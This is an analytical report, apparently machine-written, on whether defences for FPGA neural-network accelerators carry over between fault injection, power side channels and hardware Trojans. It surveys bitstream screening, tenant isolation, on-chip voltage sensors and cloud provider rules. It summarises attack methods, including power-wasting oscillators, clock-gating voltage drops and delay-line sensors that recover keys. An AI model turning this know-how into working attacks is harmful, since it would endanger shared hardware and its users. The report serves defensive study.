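# Whether Defences for FPGA Neural-Network Accelerators Carry Over Between Fault Injection, Side Channels and Trojans

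## The accelerator, the attacks and the three kinds of attacker

A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, is a chip whose logic circuits the user configures after manufacture by loading a file called a bitstream. Engineers run neural networks on FPGAs because the chip can perform many multiplications in parallel, at whatever bit width the network needs, and because a new bitstream can replace the design when the network changes. An attacker can disturb the chip's supply voltage or clock until it computes wrongly (fault injection), work out data from its power consumption (a side channel), or hide a malicious circuit in the design (a hardware Trojan). *Evolving Landscape of Attacks on AI Hardware and Robust Defenses*, by Rahaman, Paria and colleagues, sorts attacks on AI hardware into the same three classes.

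Most defences were first designed against one class of attack. Yao, Kiaei and colleagues (2021) observe in *Programmable Ring Oscillator (PRO)* that designers have traditionally developed circuit-level countermeasures for each attack separately, although in practice an adversary can combine attacks. Whether a defence against one class has any effect on another depends partly on the physics involved and partly on what the attacker can access.

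### The chip and the accelerator

An FPGA consists mainly of small configurable logic blocks and programmable switches that wire them together. Each block contains lookup tables, which store the output for every combination of a few input bits, and flip-flops, which hold one bit each and take a new value when the clock ticks (Jin, Gohil and colleagues, 2020, *Security of Cloud FPGAs*). Larger chips also have blocks of memory and ready-made multipliers. A designer describes a circuit in a hardware language or in a language such as C, and software turns the description into a netlist, a list of components and connections. The software then assigns each component to a place on the chip, chooses the wires, checks the timing and writes the bitstream. Someone who controls any of these steps can change the circuit.

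FPGAs also allow partial reconfiguration, which means an operator can load a new circuit into one region while the rest of the chip keeps running. Researchers have therefore proposed renting regions of one FPGA to several users, or tenants, at the same time. Zeitouni, Dessouky and Sadeghi (2020), in *On the Security Challenges and Risks of Multi-Tenant FPGAs in the Cloud*, point out that these tenants would be isolated logically but not physically, since their circuits share a supply voltage. The arrangement is still mostly a proposal. According to *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026), Amazon's F1 and F2 cloud services give each FPGA to a single tenant, so the sharing that attacks between tenants require is not yet available there. Experiments on such attacks are best read as tests of a service that cloud companies might offer.

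Accelerators come in two main designs, systolic and dataflow, which Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026) distinguish in *FINN-Tro*, a demonstration of a Trojan planted through the compiler. Systolic accelerators reuse one array of processing units for layer after layer, while dataflow accelerators give every layer its own units and stream data through them. AMD's Vitis AI processing unit works through the layers one at a time. The open-source tools FINN and hls4ml generate dataflow designs.

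This choice affects both attack and defence. A shared array runs the layers one after another, so they draw power in turn, and a malicious change to one processing unit can affect every layer that uses it. In a full dataflow pipeline, several layers draw power at once, and a change to one unit affects only its own layer until that layer passes on its output. According to *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks*, even two versions of the same network with different degrees of parallelism would have substantially different power signatures. A defence measured on one kind of accelerator may therefore perform differently on the other, even against the same attack.

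### One cause for voltage and clock faults

Nearly all digital circuits work in steps set by a clock. On each clock edge a row of flip-flops releases its stored bits, the bits pass through the logic, and the next row stores whatever has arrived by the following edge. The stored result is reliable only if the slowest signal path has finished in time. Zussa, Dutertre and colleagues (2013), in *Power supply glitch induced faults on FPGA*, write the condition as follows:

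T_clk > D_clk2q + D_pMax + T_setup − T_skew

T_clk is the clock period. D_clk2q is the delay between the clock edge and the change in a flip-flop's output, and D_pMax is the longest delay through the logic. T_setup is how long the arriving bit must be stable before the next clock edge, and T_skew is the slight difference between the times the clock reaches the two flip-flops.

As an illustration, an accelerator running at 300 MHz has a clock period of 3.33 ns. Its slowest path might need 3.0 ns, counting every term on the right-hand side. If a voltage drop slows this path by 12%, it needs 3.36 ns and fails. An attacker who controls the clock can break the same path at normal voltage by making a single period shorter than 3.0 ns. Both attacks violate the same inequality, the voltage attack by increasing the right-hand side and the clock attack by reducing the left-hand side.

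A signal that arrives slightly late can leave the flip-flop in an unstable state, from which it may settle on either 0 or 1, while one that arrives much too late gives a definite wrong value. Which bits fail also depends on the data, because different numbers activate different paths. The same disturbance can therefore corrupt one inference but not the next.

When the supply voltage falls, transistors charge the following wire more slowly, so delay increases. Zussa and colleagues give a first-order formula for an inverter, the simplest logic gate, in which the delay depends on the gap between the supply voltage and the threshold at which the transistor starts to conduct. A drop in supply shrinks that gap by a larger percentage. For example, with a supply of 1.0 V and a threshold of 0.4 V, the formula gives about 13% more delay for a 5% drop in voltage. Real paths include wiring and more complicated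 gates, but the trend is the same.

The supply falls because current reaches each circuit through a power distribution network, the wiring on the board and chip that feeds everything. The loss along the way is approximately

V_drop = IR + L di/dt

where I is the current, R the resistance of the network, L its inductance and di/dt the speed at which the current changes. *Hacking the Fabric* (2024) describes both terms at work on shared FPGAs: resistance produces a drop that grows with the current, and inductance produces spikes when the current changes quickly. Again with invented numbers, 10 A flowing through 2 milliohms costs 20 mV, while a rise of 5 A within a nanosecond, through 10 picohenries, costs 50 mV. The second figure is already 5% of a 1.0 V supply. An attacker can thus do a good deal by switching many circuits on at the same moment, even if their average consumption is tolerable.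 Capacitors near the chip soften the blow by supplying charge locally.

On an FPGA, this drop also affects neighbouring tenants, because all core logic on the chip shares one power distribution network, unlike the cores of a multi-core processor (Provelengios et al., 2021). *Timing Violation Induced Faults in Multi-Tenant FPGAs* reports that when an attacking tenant exploited this against random number generators, their output became biased and failed statistical tests. The output recovered once the attack stopped, so a victim who inspects the circuit afterwards may find nothing wrong with it.

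The formulas alone do not show that a sudden voltage pulse acts only through delay, so Zussa and colleagues tested this on a Xilinx Spartan-3A FPGA running AES, the standard encryption algorithm, at 100 MHz. They first shortened single clock periods in steps of 35 picoseconds until a wrong bit appeared, then applied voltage pulses while the chip processed the same data. Across 140 encryption rounds, 70% of the voltage faults were identical to the clock faults, 10% came from the second-slowest path in the round, and 20% fell in a neighbouring round. This much agreement would be hard to explain by two unrelated mechanisms, because the faults depend so closely on the data.

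The experiment tested a cipher on one older chip. The team removed a capacitor from the supply rail and needed generator pulses above 30 V to get through the supply's filtering. The timing condition also applies to a neural network's multipliers, because it depends on how long a signal path takes, not on what the path computes. The experiment's success rates, and its finding that slightly more than 90% of faults changed a single bit, may not carry over.

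The two methods also differ in precision. A clock glitch could strike one chosen cycle, whereas the voltage pulse at first spread over two or three rounds, and the team had to add a second pulse generator to sharpen it. *SoK* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of fault injection, nevertheless treats clock and voltage glitches as functionally the same. It includes upward voltage pulses, because the supply rings after the pulse and dips below its normal level. But it notes that a laser can flip a stored bit directly, and that electromagnetic pulses may disturb the moment when a flip-flop samples its input as well as the delay of a path. There is therefore a good physical basis for expecting a defence based on path delay to cover both voltage and clock faults, but a much weaker one for expecting it to cover all faults.

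### Measuring the voltage from inside

The dependence of delay on voltage that makes these faults possible also gives a way to measure voltage with ordinary logic. A ring oscillator is a loop of an odd number of inverters. Because the number is odd, the signal comes back reversed each time it goes round, and the loop never settles. Yao and colleagues give its frequency as

f = 1 / (2nt)

for n inverters with a delay of t each; the 2 is there because a full oscillation takes two trips round the loop. When the voltage falls, t rises and the frequency drops. A counter adds up the oscillations in a fixed time, and a lower count means a lower voltage.

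A time-to-digital converter (TDC) sends a signal edge down a long delay line and records how far the edge has travelled by the next clock tick. The edge covers less distance if the voltage is lower or the clock period is shorter, so the reading can respond to either side of the timing condition.

*Understanding and Comparing the Capabilities of On-Chip Voltage Sensors*, by Moini, Li and colleagues, compares ring oscillators with a time-to-digital converter (TDC) on a Xilinx Artix-7 FPGA. The ring oscillators ran at 356 MHz on average, or about 36 oscillations in a 100 ns window, so delay had to change by 2.8% before the count changed by one. With a 20 ns window, it had to change by 14.9%. The TDC, a line with 256 tapping points, responded to a change of 0.12% in a 20 ns window. Averaging three TDC runs was enough to reach 99% correlation with the average of 100 runs, while the ring oscillators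 needed 60 or 95 runs, depending on the window.

| | Ring oscillator | TDC |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity it records | oscillations in a fixed time | distance an edge travels in one clock period |
| Smallest measurable change in delay (Moini and colleagues) | 2.8% in 100 ns; 14.9% in 20 ns | 0.12% in 20 ns |
| Main difficulty | averages away short drops | needs careful placement and calibration |
| Very large voltage drops | still gives a reading | can run out of range |

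The TDC reached the limit of its range when Moini and colleagues switched on more than 800 power-wasting oscillators. Their Artix-7 board, built for studying attacks, had no capacitors to smooth the supply and carried an extra resistor that enlarged the voltage drops. On a Zynq UltraScale+ board with its capacitors in place, the effect was smaller, though the TDC could still measure it. Results from research boards will therefore tend to overstate how well both attacks and on-chip monitors work.

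Attackers and defenders build the same circuits. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) describes an experiment that used TDC sensors on a Lattice ECP5 board to recover roughly half the bytes of an AES key from up to 100,000 power traces, collected in under three hours. The same research group caused timing faults in AES by toggling on-chip oscillators at 1 to 3 MHz. For defence, Yao and colleagues spread 36 programmable ring oscillators over a Spartan-6 FPGA, reportedly using 4.1% of its resources. The oscillators can monitor the power supply for faults or, by changing frequency at random, add noise that obscures a cipher's power consumption. *SHIELD* (2023) also uses ring-oscillator counters to monitor power and make noise.

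A ring of inverters can therefore measure voltage or generate noise, and enough of them together can pull the voltage down. Banning the circuit from a shared chip also takes it away from defenders. Yao and colleagues also exclude from their threat model an adversary who tampers with the sensor itself. That exclusion is reasonable when the attacker is an ordinary co-tenant, but much less so when the attacker has altered the design.

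### What the attacks threaten

Security engineers usually separate confidentiality (keeping the user's data and the model secret), integrity (keeping the weights and results correct) and availability (keeping the service running). *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2024), an MIT-led survey, uses these terms for neural-network accelerators. The attack classes do not match these three goals one to one.

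A power side channel leaks information about the data or model through changes in power consumption, so the immediate threat is to confidentiality. The leak exists because the current a circuit draws depends on the numbers it processes. In simple power analysis, the attacker looks for visible features of the power trace, such as the boundaries between layers. In correlation power analysis, the attacker makes several guesses at a secret value, predicts the power consumption for each, and keeps the guess that best fits the measurements.

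Lee and colleagues explain that many processing units run at once and mix their signals, and that a network has far more secret weights than a cipher has key bits. Most attacks therefore aim at the model's architecture, such as the number and size of its layers. Attackers have recovered inputs mainly when the inputs were simple images on a plain background, whose outlines show up as power changes in the first layer. Xu, Arafin and Qu (2021), in *Security of Neural Networks from Hardware Perspective*, add that researchers who recover inputs by power analysis assume a known network, and those who recover weights assume known inputs. The recent paper *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks* also sets conditions. It assumes that the attacker can synchronise the measurements with the victim's inference, and its experiments used a slowed victim clock to obtain about two sensor readings per cycle.

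Fault injection mainly threatens integrity, and its effect depends on whether the fault hits a computation or a stored weight. A timing fault in a multiplier corrupts only the calculation under way, but Lee and colleagues report an attack in which glitches in 0.1% of clock cycles significantly reduced a network's accuracy. A changed bit in a stored weight affects every later inference until someone reloads the weights. Neural networks tolerate small random errors fairly well, so attackers have to choose which bits to flip. With full knowledge of the network, they can reduce some models to random guessing with only 10 to 20 flips. In one demonstration, attackers made about 20 flips in at most 100 seconds using Rowhammer, which disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows.

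Weights can also be attacked while they travel from external memory to the FPGA. *Deep-Dup* (2020) describes how a voltage drop during this transfer can make the receiver record one package of weights twice. This is a timing fault, but the wrong weights remain after it ends. The Rowhammer flips happen in a separate memory chip, so a sensor for the FPGA's core voltage would not be expected to detect them.

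Faults can also threaten confidentiality and availability. An attacker may be able to work out model parameters by comparing correct and faulty outputs, and a large enough voltage drop can reset the whole board. Conversely, a leaked architecture can provide some of the knowledge that more precise fault attacks require.

A hardware Trojan consists of a trigger, which responds to a rare event, and a payload, which then does the damage. Xu and colleagues classify the triggering event as a signal on a hidden pin, a particular input or intermediate value, or a particular sequence of inputs. Ordinary functional tests may never set off the trigger. According to Lee and colleagues, the payload may leak information, change results, glitch the clock or drain a battery, so Trojans can threaten all three properties.

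Whether a fault defence helps against a Trojan depends on the Trojan's payload. A Trojan that glitches the clock violates the same timing condition as an attacker with a signal generator, so a sensor built against fault injection might catch it. Swapping two output scores violates no timing condition, so a timing sensor would miss a Trojan that does this.

### Who the attacker is

Lee and colleagues divide hardware threats by which parts of the system can still be trusted. In the first case, the attacker can reach only off-chip components, such as external memory and its bus, and the accelerator is sound. In the second, the attacker can also target on-chip structures by measuring power and radiation or by disturbing the voltage and clock. In the third, a Trojan has altered the accelerator, so it no longer matches its design.

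This is a good division for deciding what to protect. Judging defences on FPGAs requires a second division as well, because attackers as different as a user who rents part of the chip and a thief with the board on a bench can exploit the same on-chip weakness.

A *co-tenant attacker* controls another circuit on the same FPGA but cannot touch the device. This attacker can install sensors and power-wasting circuits in the region the operator assigns, within the rules the operator enforces. A *physical attacker* holds the device and can measure or change its power supply, clock and temperature, and can often reach the external memory. A *supply-chain attacker* can alter the design, a purchased component, the tools or the bitstream before the accelerator runs.

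| Attacker | Controls | What the defender must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Co-tenant | a circuit in another region; through it, part of the load on the shared supply | the board, the victim's own design, and the operator's separation of regions |
| Physical | external supply, clock and temperature; often external memory | the inside of the chip and the loaded design |
| Supply-chain | the design, its components, its tools or the bitstream | some independent reference: a trusted specification, tool or check |

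Each defence adds its own assumptions. An operator who inspects circuits before loading them protects tenants from each other, but the tenants have to trust the operator, and inspection does not stop an attacker who attaches a voltage generator to the board. An on-chip sensor can respond to disturbances from both another tenant's circuit and a voltage generator, but if it counts oscillations against an external clock, a physical attacker controls that clock. If the attacker is in the supply chain, the defender cannot assume that the sensor and its alarm are in the chip as designed.

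Jin and colleagues list four kinds of attacker for cloud FPGAs: malicious cloud providers, co-tenants, suppliers of ready-made circuit components, and design tools. The last two are supply-chain attackers in this report's terms. A malicious provider has physical access and, on commercial platforms, also controls the step that turns the customer's design into a bitstream, so it combines the powers of the physical and supply-chain attackers. Encrypted computation is the defence usually proposed against such a provider, but Jin and colleagues describe it as very slow.

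Attackers can also work together. Moini and colleagues cite an experiment in which one circuit sent data at 8 Mbit/s by varying its power consumption, and a TDC elsewhere on the same FPGA received it. A Trojan inside the victim's design could use such a channel to pass secrets to a co-tenant. The defender would then face two of the attackers in the table at once, using both a Trojan and a power side channel.

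### What it would mean for a defence to generalise

Saying a defence "generalises" can mean at least three things. The most modest is that it stops new attacks of the class it was designed for. Provelengios et al. explain why even this is difficult. Scans of a netlist or bitstream can detect many power-wasting circuits, but new kinds keep appearing, as with computer viruses. A scanner that caught the new kinds would generalise in this sense, but might still do nothing about an attacker who only observes side channels.

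A defence may also stop attacks of a different class. Noise generators that hide a power trace would generalise in this stronger sense if they also prevented or revealed fault injection. Whether defences generalise this way matters in practice because one that works against a single class can fail when the attacker adds another. Yao and colleagues mention combined attacks in which injected faults help break masking, a side-channel defence that splits each secret value into random shares.

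Finally, a defence may keep working alongside other defences. This is a separate property, and two defences that work well alone can lack it. For example, a noise generator deliberately varies the supply voltage. A voltage sensor on the same power distribution network will register that variation along with any attack, so its designer has to widen the alarm threshold, subtract the known noise, or accept false alarms. Each choice has a drawback that does not appear when the sensor is tested alone.

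This report mainly examines whether a defence against one class of attack also works against another, and whether it still works when combined with other defences. It discusses resistance to new variants of the original attack where that bears on either question.

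## Checking circuits before they are loaded onto a shared FPGA

An operator who rents out parts of one FPGA can inspect each tenant's circuit before loading it and reject any that could harm other tenants. A malicious tenant needs circuits that draw a lot of power to cause faults, and a voltage sensor to eavesdrop. Either has to be in the submitted design, so a single inspection could in principle stop both fault injection and power side channels. How well this works depends on whether the harmful circuits have a structure that ordinary designs lack.

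### From bitstream to verdict

In 2018, Gnad, Rapp and colleagues presented what they call a first attempt at such a check in *Checking for Electrical Level Security Threats in Bitstreams for Multi-Tenant FPGAs*. They chose Lattice iCE40 FPGAs because other engineers had already worked out the bitstream format. Their checker turns the bitstream back into a netlist, then runs two tests on it.

The first test searches for combinational loops, such as ring oscillators, which are closed signal paths with no flip-flop. The software treats the netlist as a graph, ignores the flip-flops, and looks for groups of gates in which a signal can travel from any gate to any other. It then checks whether an outside signal can switch the loop on and whether other logic reads its output. An attacker causes faults by switching on many oscillators together, so the software compares the number of loops with an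 experimentally chosen limit and looks for a control signal they share. A sensor needs only one loop with a readable output, so even one such loop is suspicious.

The second test is a timing analysis meant to catch TDCs. The flip-flops along a TDC's delay line sample a signal that is still travelling, which breaks the timing condition every ordinary circuit has to meet. The checker therefore flags any path that is too slow for its clock. Designers can normally tell the timing software to ignore a path, but the rebuilt netlist no longer contains those instructions, so an attacker cannot use them to hide a sensor. Honest tenants lose their instructions too, so the checker will also flag legitimate circuits that need them, as circuits that pass signals between two clocks often do. The analysis also has to cover every clock setting the tenant could select at runtime, because a delay line that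 meets its timing at a slow clock may act as a sensor at a faster one.

Gnad and colleagues tested the method on a design that combined both attacks. Its 1,920 ring oscillators, which used about a quarter of the chip's logic, crashed the board, and its TDC recovered an AES key after about 40,000 traces. The checker isolated the oscillators and the register that switched them on, and the timing analysis identified the end of the delay line as the slowest path. The checks took about two minutes in total. The experiment shows that both structures can be recognised in a real bitstream, but they did not measure how many harmless designs the rules would reject. They concede that the timing rule is too strict and that power-hungry logic built with flip-flops could get past the loop rule.

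A checker could also search for a clock signal that enters a delay line as data, an unusual connection found in some TDCs. Some checkers look for a signal that feeds a very large number of elements, because an attacker can use it to switch them all at once.

| Structure | Possible use in an attack | Test | Main weakness of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many loops with a common control signal | voltage drops | graph search and a count | clocked circuits need no loop |
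| One loop with a readable output | ring-oscillator sensor | graph search | flags some harmless loops |
| Paths too slow for their clock | TDC | timing analysis | flags legitimate clock crossings |
| Clock used as data | TDC | tracing the clock wires | some ordinary clock circuits do this too |
| One signal feeding very many elements | sudden change in current | counting connections | ordinary reset signals do this too |

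### Circuits that pass the loop test

*FPGADefender* (2020), a scanner from the University of Manchester, extended the search to other self-oscillating circuits on Xilinx UltraScale+ chips. Nassar, AlZughbi and colleagues explain in *LoopBreaker* that this was necessary because an oscillator can send its feedback through a latch or a multiplexer instead of a lookup table, and Xilinx's design software, Vivado, then does not report a combinational loop. They also describe a non-oscillating attack that writes opposite values to the same memory address through two ports, which causes short circuits inside the memory.

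Later attacks look even more like ordinary designs. *Meta-Scanner*, by Nassar, Krautter and colleagues, discusses slightly modified AES modules that cause large voltage swings when they process particular input patterns. A netlist search finds an encryption circuit, which is normal for a tenant to use. The harm comes partly from data that arrives after the inspection.

### Neighbors From Hell

Boutros, Hall and colleagues (2020) ran the most relevant test for neural networks in *Neighbors From Hell*. They divided the FPGA on an Intel Stratix 10 card into two user regions, or roles, one for the victim and one for the attacker. Each role had a little over 40% of the chip's logic, leaving about 13% for the operator's own circuits. The roles had no logical connection through which the attacker could interfere, and the design software kept each role's logic and wiring inside its own area.

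The team built three attack circuits. The first was a conventional array of ring oscillators, which a loop check would reject. The second consisted of XOR gates whose inputs changed on every clock cycle, and the third added the chip's multipliers and memory blocks. The second and third contained no combinational loops and used clock gating, a standard power-saving technique that stops the clock to part of a circuit while it is idle. When the clock restarts, thousands of flip-flops and the long clock wires start switching at once, so the current rises abruptly and the L di/dt term in the voltage-drop formula becomes large. The attacker needed only Intel's own clock-control component to do this.

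Boutros and colleagues first used small detectors as the victim, each recording whether a signal had arrived late. Up to about 200 more detector paths failed when the loop-free circuits ran continuously than when the attacker was off, and periodic clock gating added about 45. Some paths failed at clock frequencies that Intel's timing software had reported as safe. The XOR circuit was almost as effective as the ring oscillators at their highest usable setting, and the circuit with multipliers and memories was stronger still. An honest tenant who aggressively gates the clock of a large circuit could cause similar faults by accident.

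The team then replaced the detectors with HPIPE, a pipelined accelerator, running the image classifier MobileNet-V1 on 50,000 ImageNet pictures. At its safe frequency of 540 MHz, the accelerator lost no accuracy, even under the strongest attack. It could run 18% faster during an attack before accuracy suffered, compared with 27 to 31% faster when the attacker was off, so the attack used up only part of its timing margin. Above 680 MHz with the XOR attacker, or 650 MHz with the stronger one, the accelerator could no longer finish processing all the pictures because its control logic began to fail. This logic decides which multiplication comes next and cannot tolerate errors, although the network can tolerate some wrong multiplications.

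This result is reassuring about untargeted faults on that accelerator. It is weaker evidence about an attacker who times the disturbance to hit a sensitive layer, because the experiment measured average accuracy under an attack that used no knowledge of the model. The card was also new, and Boutros and colleagues expect ageing to reduce the safety margin added by Intel's software, which averaged 13% of the longest path delay in the test designs. HPIPE keeps all its weights on the chip, so the result does not cover attacks on weights in transit from external memory, such as the one in *Deep-Dup*.

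Boutros and colleagues infer from the structure of the two loop-free circuits that checkers cannot detect them, but report no run of an actual checker. They clocked the XOR attacker at 750 MHz whether or not it met its own timing. The timing rule that Gnad and colleagues wrote to find sensors might therefore reject it, even though it is not a sensor. An attacker could probably avoid this by lowering the clock until the circuit met its timing, but the voltage drop would be smaller.

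### What separating the tenants achieves

Keeping tenants in separate areas weakened the attack. The attacker then needed about 75% of the ring oscillators to cause faults at supposedly safe frequencies, compared with about 50% when the design software could place the attacker's circuit around the victim's. Distance alone is unlikely to solve the problem. Boutros and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on a smaller Intel FPGA that caused faults 42 columns of logic away from the centre of the attacking circuit.

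Separation works better against another form of eavesdropping. A signal on a long wire slightly affects the wire next to it, and researchers have used this effect to extract an AES key. The attacker's wire has to run directly beside the victim's, so an empty strip between regions should prevent this attack, though it doesn't protect against attacks through the shared power supply.

Boutros and colleagues propose that future FPGAs have separate voltage islands, so that each tenant draws from its own part of the power distribution network. Gnad and colleagues mention the same remedy for both faults and power measurements, but note that it requires a new generation of chips. Islands fed by the same regulator on the board would probably still affect each other somewhat. Boutros and colleagues also suggest placing a few of their timing detectors inside the victim's role and lowering the accelerator's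 clock when they detect late signals, which would use less than 1% additional resources.

### Would a power limit be enough?

If the harmful circuits have no distinctive shape, an operator might instead refuse any design that is likely to draw too much power. This requires a reliable power estimate, and Meta-Scanner found Vivado's estimate very inaccurate for several published attacks, especially those built from many small repeated blocks. In the paper's separate classifiers for each type of circuit, estimated power contributed 44% of the decision for the AES-based attack but nothing for a "glitch" attack, which wastes power through many brief, unnecessary signal changes.

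Even a perfect estimate of average power would miss the danger from clock gating, which does its damage through a sudden change in current. A strict power limit would also turn away the customers the service is meant for, because an accelerator that performs well keeps as much of the chip busy as it can, as a power-wasting circuit does. HPIPE, for example, used about a quarter of the Stratix 10's logic and multipliers and 44% of its memory blocks, and ran at 540 MHz.

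Meta-Scanner combines the power estimate with four bitstream features that describe how much of the region a design uses and how often configuration data repeats. The team tested it on 475 designs for a Xilinx board, including some neural networks. Meta-Scanner classified 97.9% correctly, compared with 84.0% for earlier checkers, and reached 96.8% on newly introduced attacks. However, the 475 designs were combinations and variants of only 26 basic circuits, so many test designs closely resembled designs in the training data. The team could not obtain real customer designs.

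The scanner sorts designs into red, yellow and green. The operator refuses red designs, places green ones freely, and allows at most one yellow design on each FPGA. The yellow class exists because two tenants can together crash a board that neither could crash alone. In the team's tests, an attack based on the SHA hash function needed 21.9% of the chip's lookup tables to crash the board, and one based on the DES cipher needed 27.0%. Run together, they crashed it with 14.6% and 18.0%. An AES-based attack using 13.9% also crashed the board, after more than two minutes, with help from another tenant's large, harmless design. Limiting each tenant is therefore not enough unless the whole chip also has a limit. Large neural-network accelerators would probably be yellow, so two of them could not share an FPGA.

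This approach also loses the double coverage that made screening attractive, because Nassar and colleagues designed Meta-Scanner only for circuits that disturb the voltage. A TDC is small and uses little power, so none of the five features gives much reason to suspect it. An operator who also wants protection against eavesdropping would still need the structural checks.

### Stopping a circuit that passed

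Because some harmful circuits will get through screening, researchers have combined it with ways of shutting down a tenant at runtime. Provelengios, Holcomb and Tessier (2021), in *Mitigating Voltage Attacks in Multi-Tenant FPGAs*, used on-chip monitoring to locate an attack on a Stratix 10 and stop the attacking region's clock within 21 µs, before the board reset. Stopping the clock should work against circuits that depend on an external clock, like the clock-gated ones of Boutros and colleagues, but it does not stop self-oscillating circuits, which don't need one.

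LoopBreaker disconnects the wiring inside the attacker's region instead. A region is usually cleared by loading an empty design over it, but this took about 200 µs in tests by Nassar and colleagues, while realistic attacks crashed the FPGA in 12 to 26 µs. They isolated the single configuration command that disables the connections and could then stop an attack in 1.5 µs. However, the region to switch off must be known in advance. The rule of one yellow tenant per chip identifies that region, so the two defences depend on each other here.

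A fast shut-off can keep the service available, but the inference in progress may already be wrong. An accelerator running at 540 MHz completes 810 clock cycles in 1.5 µs, and a timing fault needs only one. The monitor also won't react to a tenant who only observes side channels, because that causes no voltage drop.

### What a commercial provider enforces

Amazon Web Services (AWS) divides each FPGA in its current F2 service between the Shell, which contains Amazon's management and communication circuits, and the Custom Logic, which contains the customer's design. AWS says the customer's part has 88% of the usable resources in one configuration. This layout leaves room for only one customer per chip, which agrees with the description of F2 in *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks*, although the AWS documentation does not explicitly rule out sharing. Jin and colleagues reported in 2020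 that the older F1 service ruled out sharing because of security concerns. AWS set 20 December 2025 as the retirement date for F1, so attacks demonstrated on F1 concern a service that customers can no longer rent.

According to AWS's *Amazon FPGA Images (AFIs) Guide*, customers upload a design checkpoint (a compiled version of the circuit) rather than a finished bitstream, and AWS creates the loadable image from it. AWS can therefore run its checks on the design directly, without reverse-engineering a bitstream as Gnad and colleagues did.

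AWS rejects any F2 design with a combinational loop. It also forbids 15 built-in components, including the ports through which a circuit could reconfigure the chip and SYSMON, the chip's voltage and temperature monitor. AWS says the purpose is to keep the platform stable and reliable. Its published list of errors has no entry for delay-line sensors or high switching activity, although AWS may also run unpublished checks. The TDCs that *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks* used to recover recognisable input images would fall under the timing rule of Gnad and colleagues, but not obviously under this list. That gap matters much less on F2 than it would on a shared chip, because each FPGA has only one customer.

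The ban on loops blocks some honest customers' designs. In *Combinatorial Loop*, a thread on AWS's support forum, a customer describes a design in which multiplexers connect lookup tables in different ways. The control register would never select a combination that closed the loop, but the software still detected a possible loop. AWS replied that F1 did not allow combinatorial loops. The ban also rules out ring oscillators used for defence.

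AWS, a large commercial provider, has adopted the simplest structural check, though other providers' rules may differ. AWS appears to rely mainly on giving each customer a whole FPGA, which removes the co-tenant attacker but also the savings that sharing was meant to bring.

### Attackers outside the inspection

Screening does not stop a physical attacker, who adds nothing to the inspected design. It also requires tenants to trust the operator. Nassar and colleagues object that it may force tenants to reveal their designs. If the weights are compiled into the accelerator, the operator receives those too. Bitstream encryption, the usual way to keep an FPGA design secret, does not solve this because cloud tenants do not deliver their designs as bitstreams, as *Multi-Tenant Cloud FPGA* (2022) explains.

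A Trojan inside the victim's own accelerator is a different case because the operator does inspect that design. If the Trojan contains a ring oscillator or a delay line, the structural rules may find it. A Trojan that waits for a particular input and then swaps two output scores needs only a comparator and a few multiplexers, which every accelerator contains in large numbers. It has no loop, meets its timing and uses almost no power. The operator has no specification of what the network should compute, so it cannot tell the swap from a legitimate function. Detecting the swap is a task for verification of the design itself.

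## Voltage and clock sensors on the chip

Sensors on the chip keep working while the accelerator runs, whereas screening ends once the operator loads a circuit. Since voltage and clock faults both make signals arrive too late for the clock, one sensor can in principle respond to a co-tenant, a physical attacker and some Trojans. However, a sensor only produces a number, which other circuits have to evaluate and act on before the attack succeeds.

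### From a disturbance to a response

The chain begins when a disturbance changes the voltage or timing at the sensor, which turns the change into a reading. A comparator checks the reading against a threshold and raises an alarm if it is outside the permitted range. The alarm does not protect the chip by itself, so it must start a response, such as clearing the registers that hold a key. *NonSense* (Cetin, Seyed Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2026), a study of how FPGA tamper sensors fail, argues that designers should judge the whole chain by whether the response finishes in time.

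A ring-oscillator sensor can miss a short voltage drop because its count covers the whole interval between readings. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the oscillator runs at 200 MHz and a counter reads it every microsecond, so the normal count is 200. If the supply drops by 5% for the whole microsecond, the first-order formula of Zussa and colleagues gives about 13% more delay, and the count falls to 177, which almost any threshold would catch. If the same drop lasts only 10 ns, the ring loses about a quarter of one oscillation and the count hardly changes. Yet 10 ns is three clock cycles of an accelerator running at 300 MHz, and one cycle is enough for a timing fault.

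The threshold has to lie outside the normal range of readings. Yao and colleagues say the designer must measure this range first, because temperature, jitter and manufacturing differences shift the count. A neural-network accelerator probably has a wider normal range than a small cipher, since its current jumps whenever a large layer starts or finishes. If the threshold is loose enough that these jumps don't trigger an alarm, an attack that causes a jump of the same size won't trigger one either. The layers run in a known order, so the designer could set a separate threshold for each, but this would take more calibration.

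A response to a sensor alarm can clear a register synchronously, at the next clock edge, or asynchronously, through the register's reset input, which works without a clock. An accelerator could also discard the current inference and repeat it, though whether it can stop depends on its task.

### What each monitor can detect

AMD's FPGAs have a built-in analogue-to-digital converter, called XADC or SYSMON depending on the chip family, which measures supply voltages and temperature and can raise an alarm when a value leaves a set range. Most FPGAs also have phase-locked loops (PLLs), circuits that generate the working clock by adjusting an oscillator until it matches a reference clock. A PLL's lock signal shows whether the two still match. Designers can build other sensors, such as ring oscillators and TDCs, from ordinary logic and place them where they like.

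A clock monitor can also be a chain of buffers through which the clock signal travels. While the clock runs, some points along the chain carry a 0 and others a 1. If the clock stops, every point eventually settles on the same value, and a simple gate detects this.

| Monitor | Disturbances it can detect | Disturbances it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ring oscillator with counter | voltage drops that last for much of the counting window | drops of a few clock cycles; a single short clock period |
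| TDC | brief voltage drops and short clock periods, within its range | a stopped clock, which also stops new readings |
| Built-in voltage converter | slow changes in supply voltage | drops faster than its conversion and alarm logic |
| PLL lock signal | loss of the reference clock, or a large change in it | many brief glitches; a clock stopped after the PLL |
| Buffer chain | a clock that stays still for longer than the chain's delay | a glitch during which the clock keeps running |

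The PLL's weakness matters for accelerators that use clock gating, because the PLL keeps running and its lock signal doesn't change when one part of the circuit has no clock. A buffer chain placed after the gate would detect the stop, but it would also raise an alarm every time the accelerator legitimately paused that part.

Several of these sensors respond to more than one cause. A lower TDC reading may come from a voltage drop, a shorter clock period, a change in temperature or an ageing chip. This helps if the defence reacts the same way to all of them, but it makes an attack harder to distinguish from an ordinary change in temperature.

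An attacker who only measures power consumption triggers none of these monitors, so Yao and colleagues also use their ring oscillator to generate noise.

### The programmable ring oscillator

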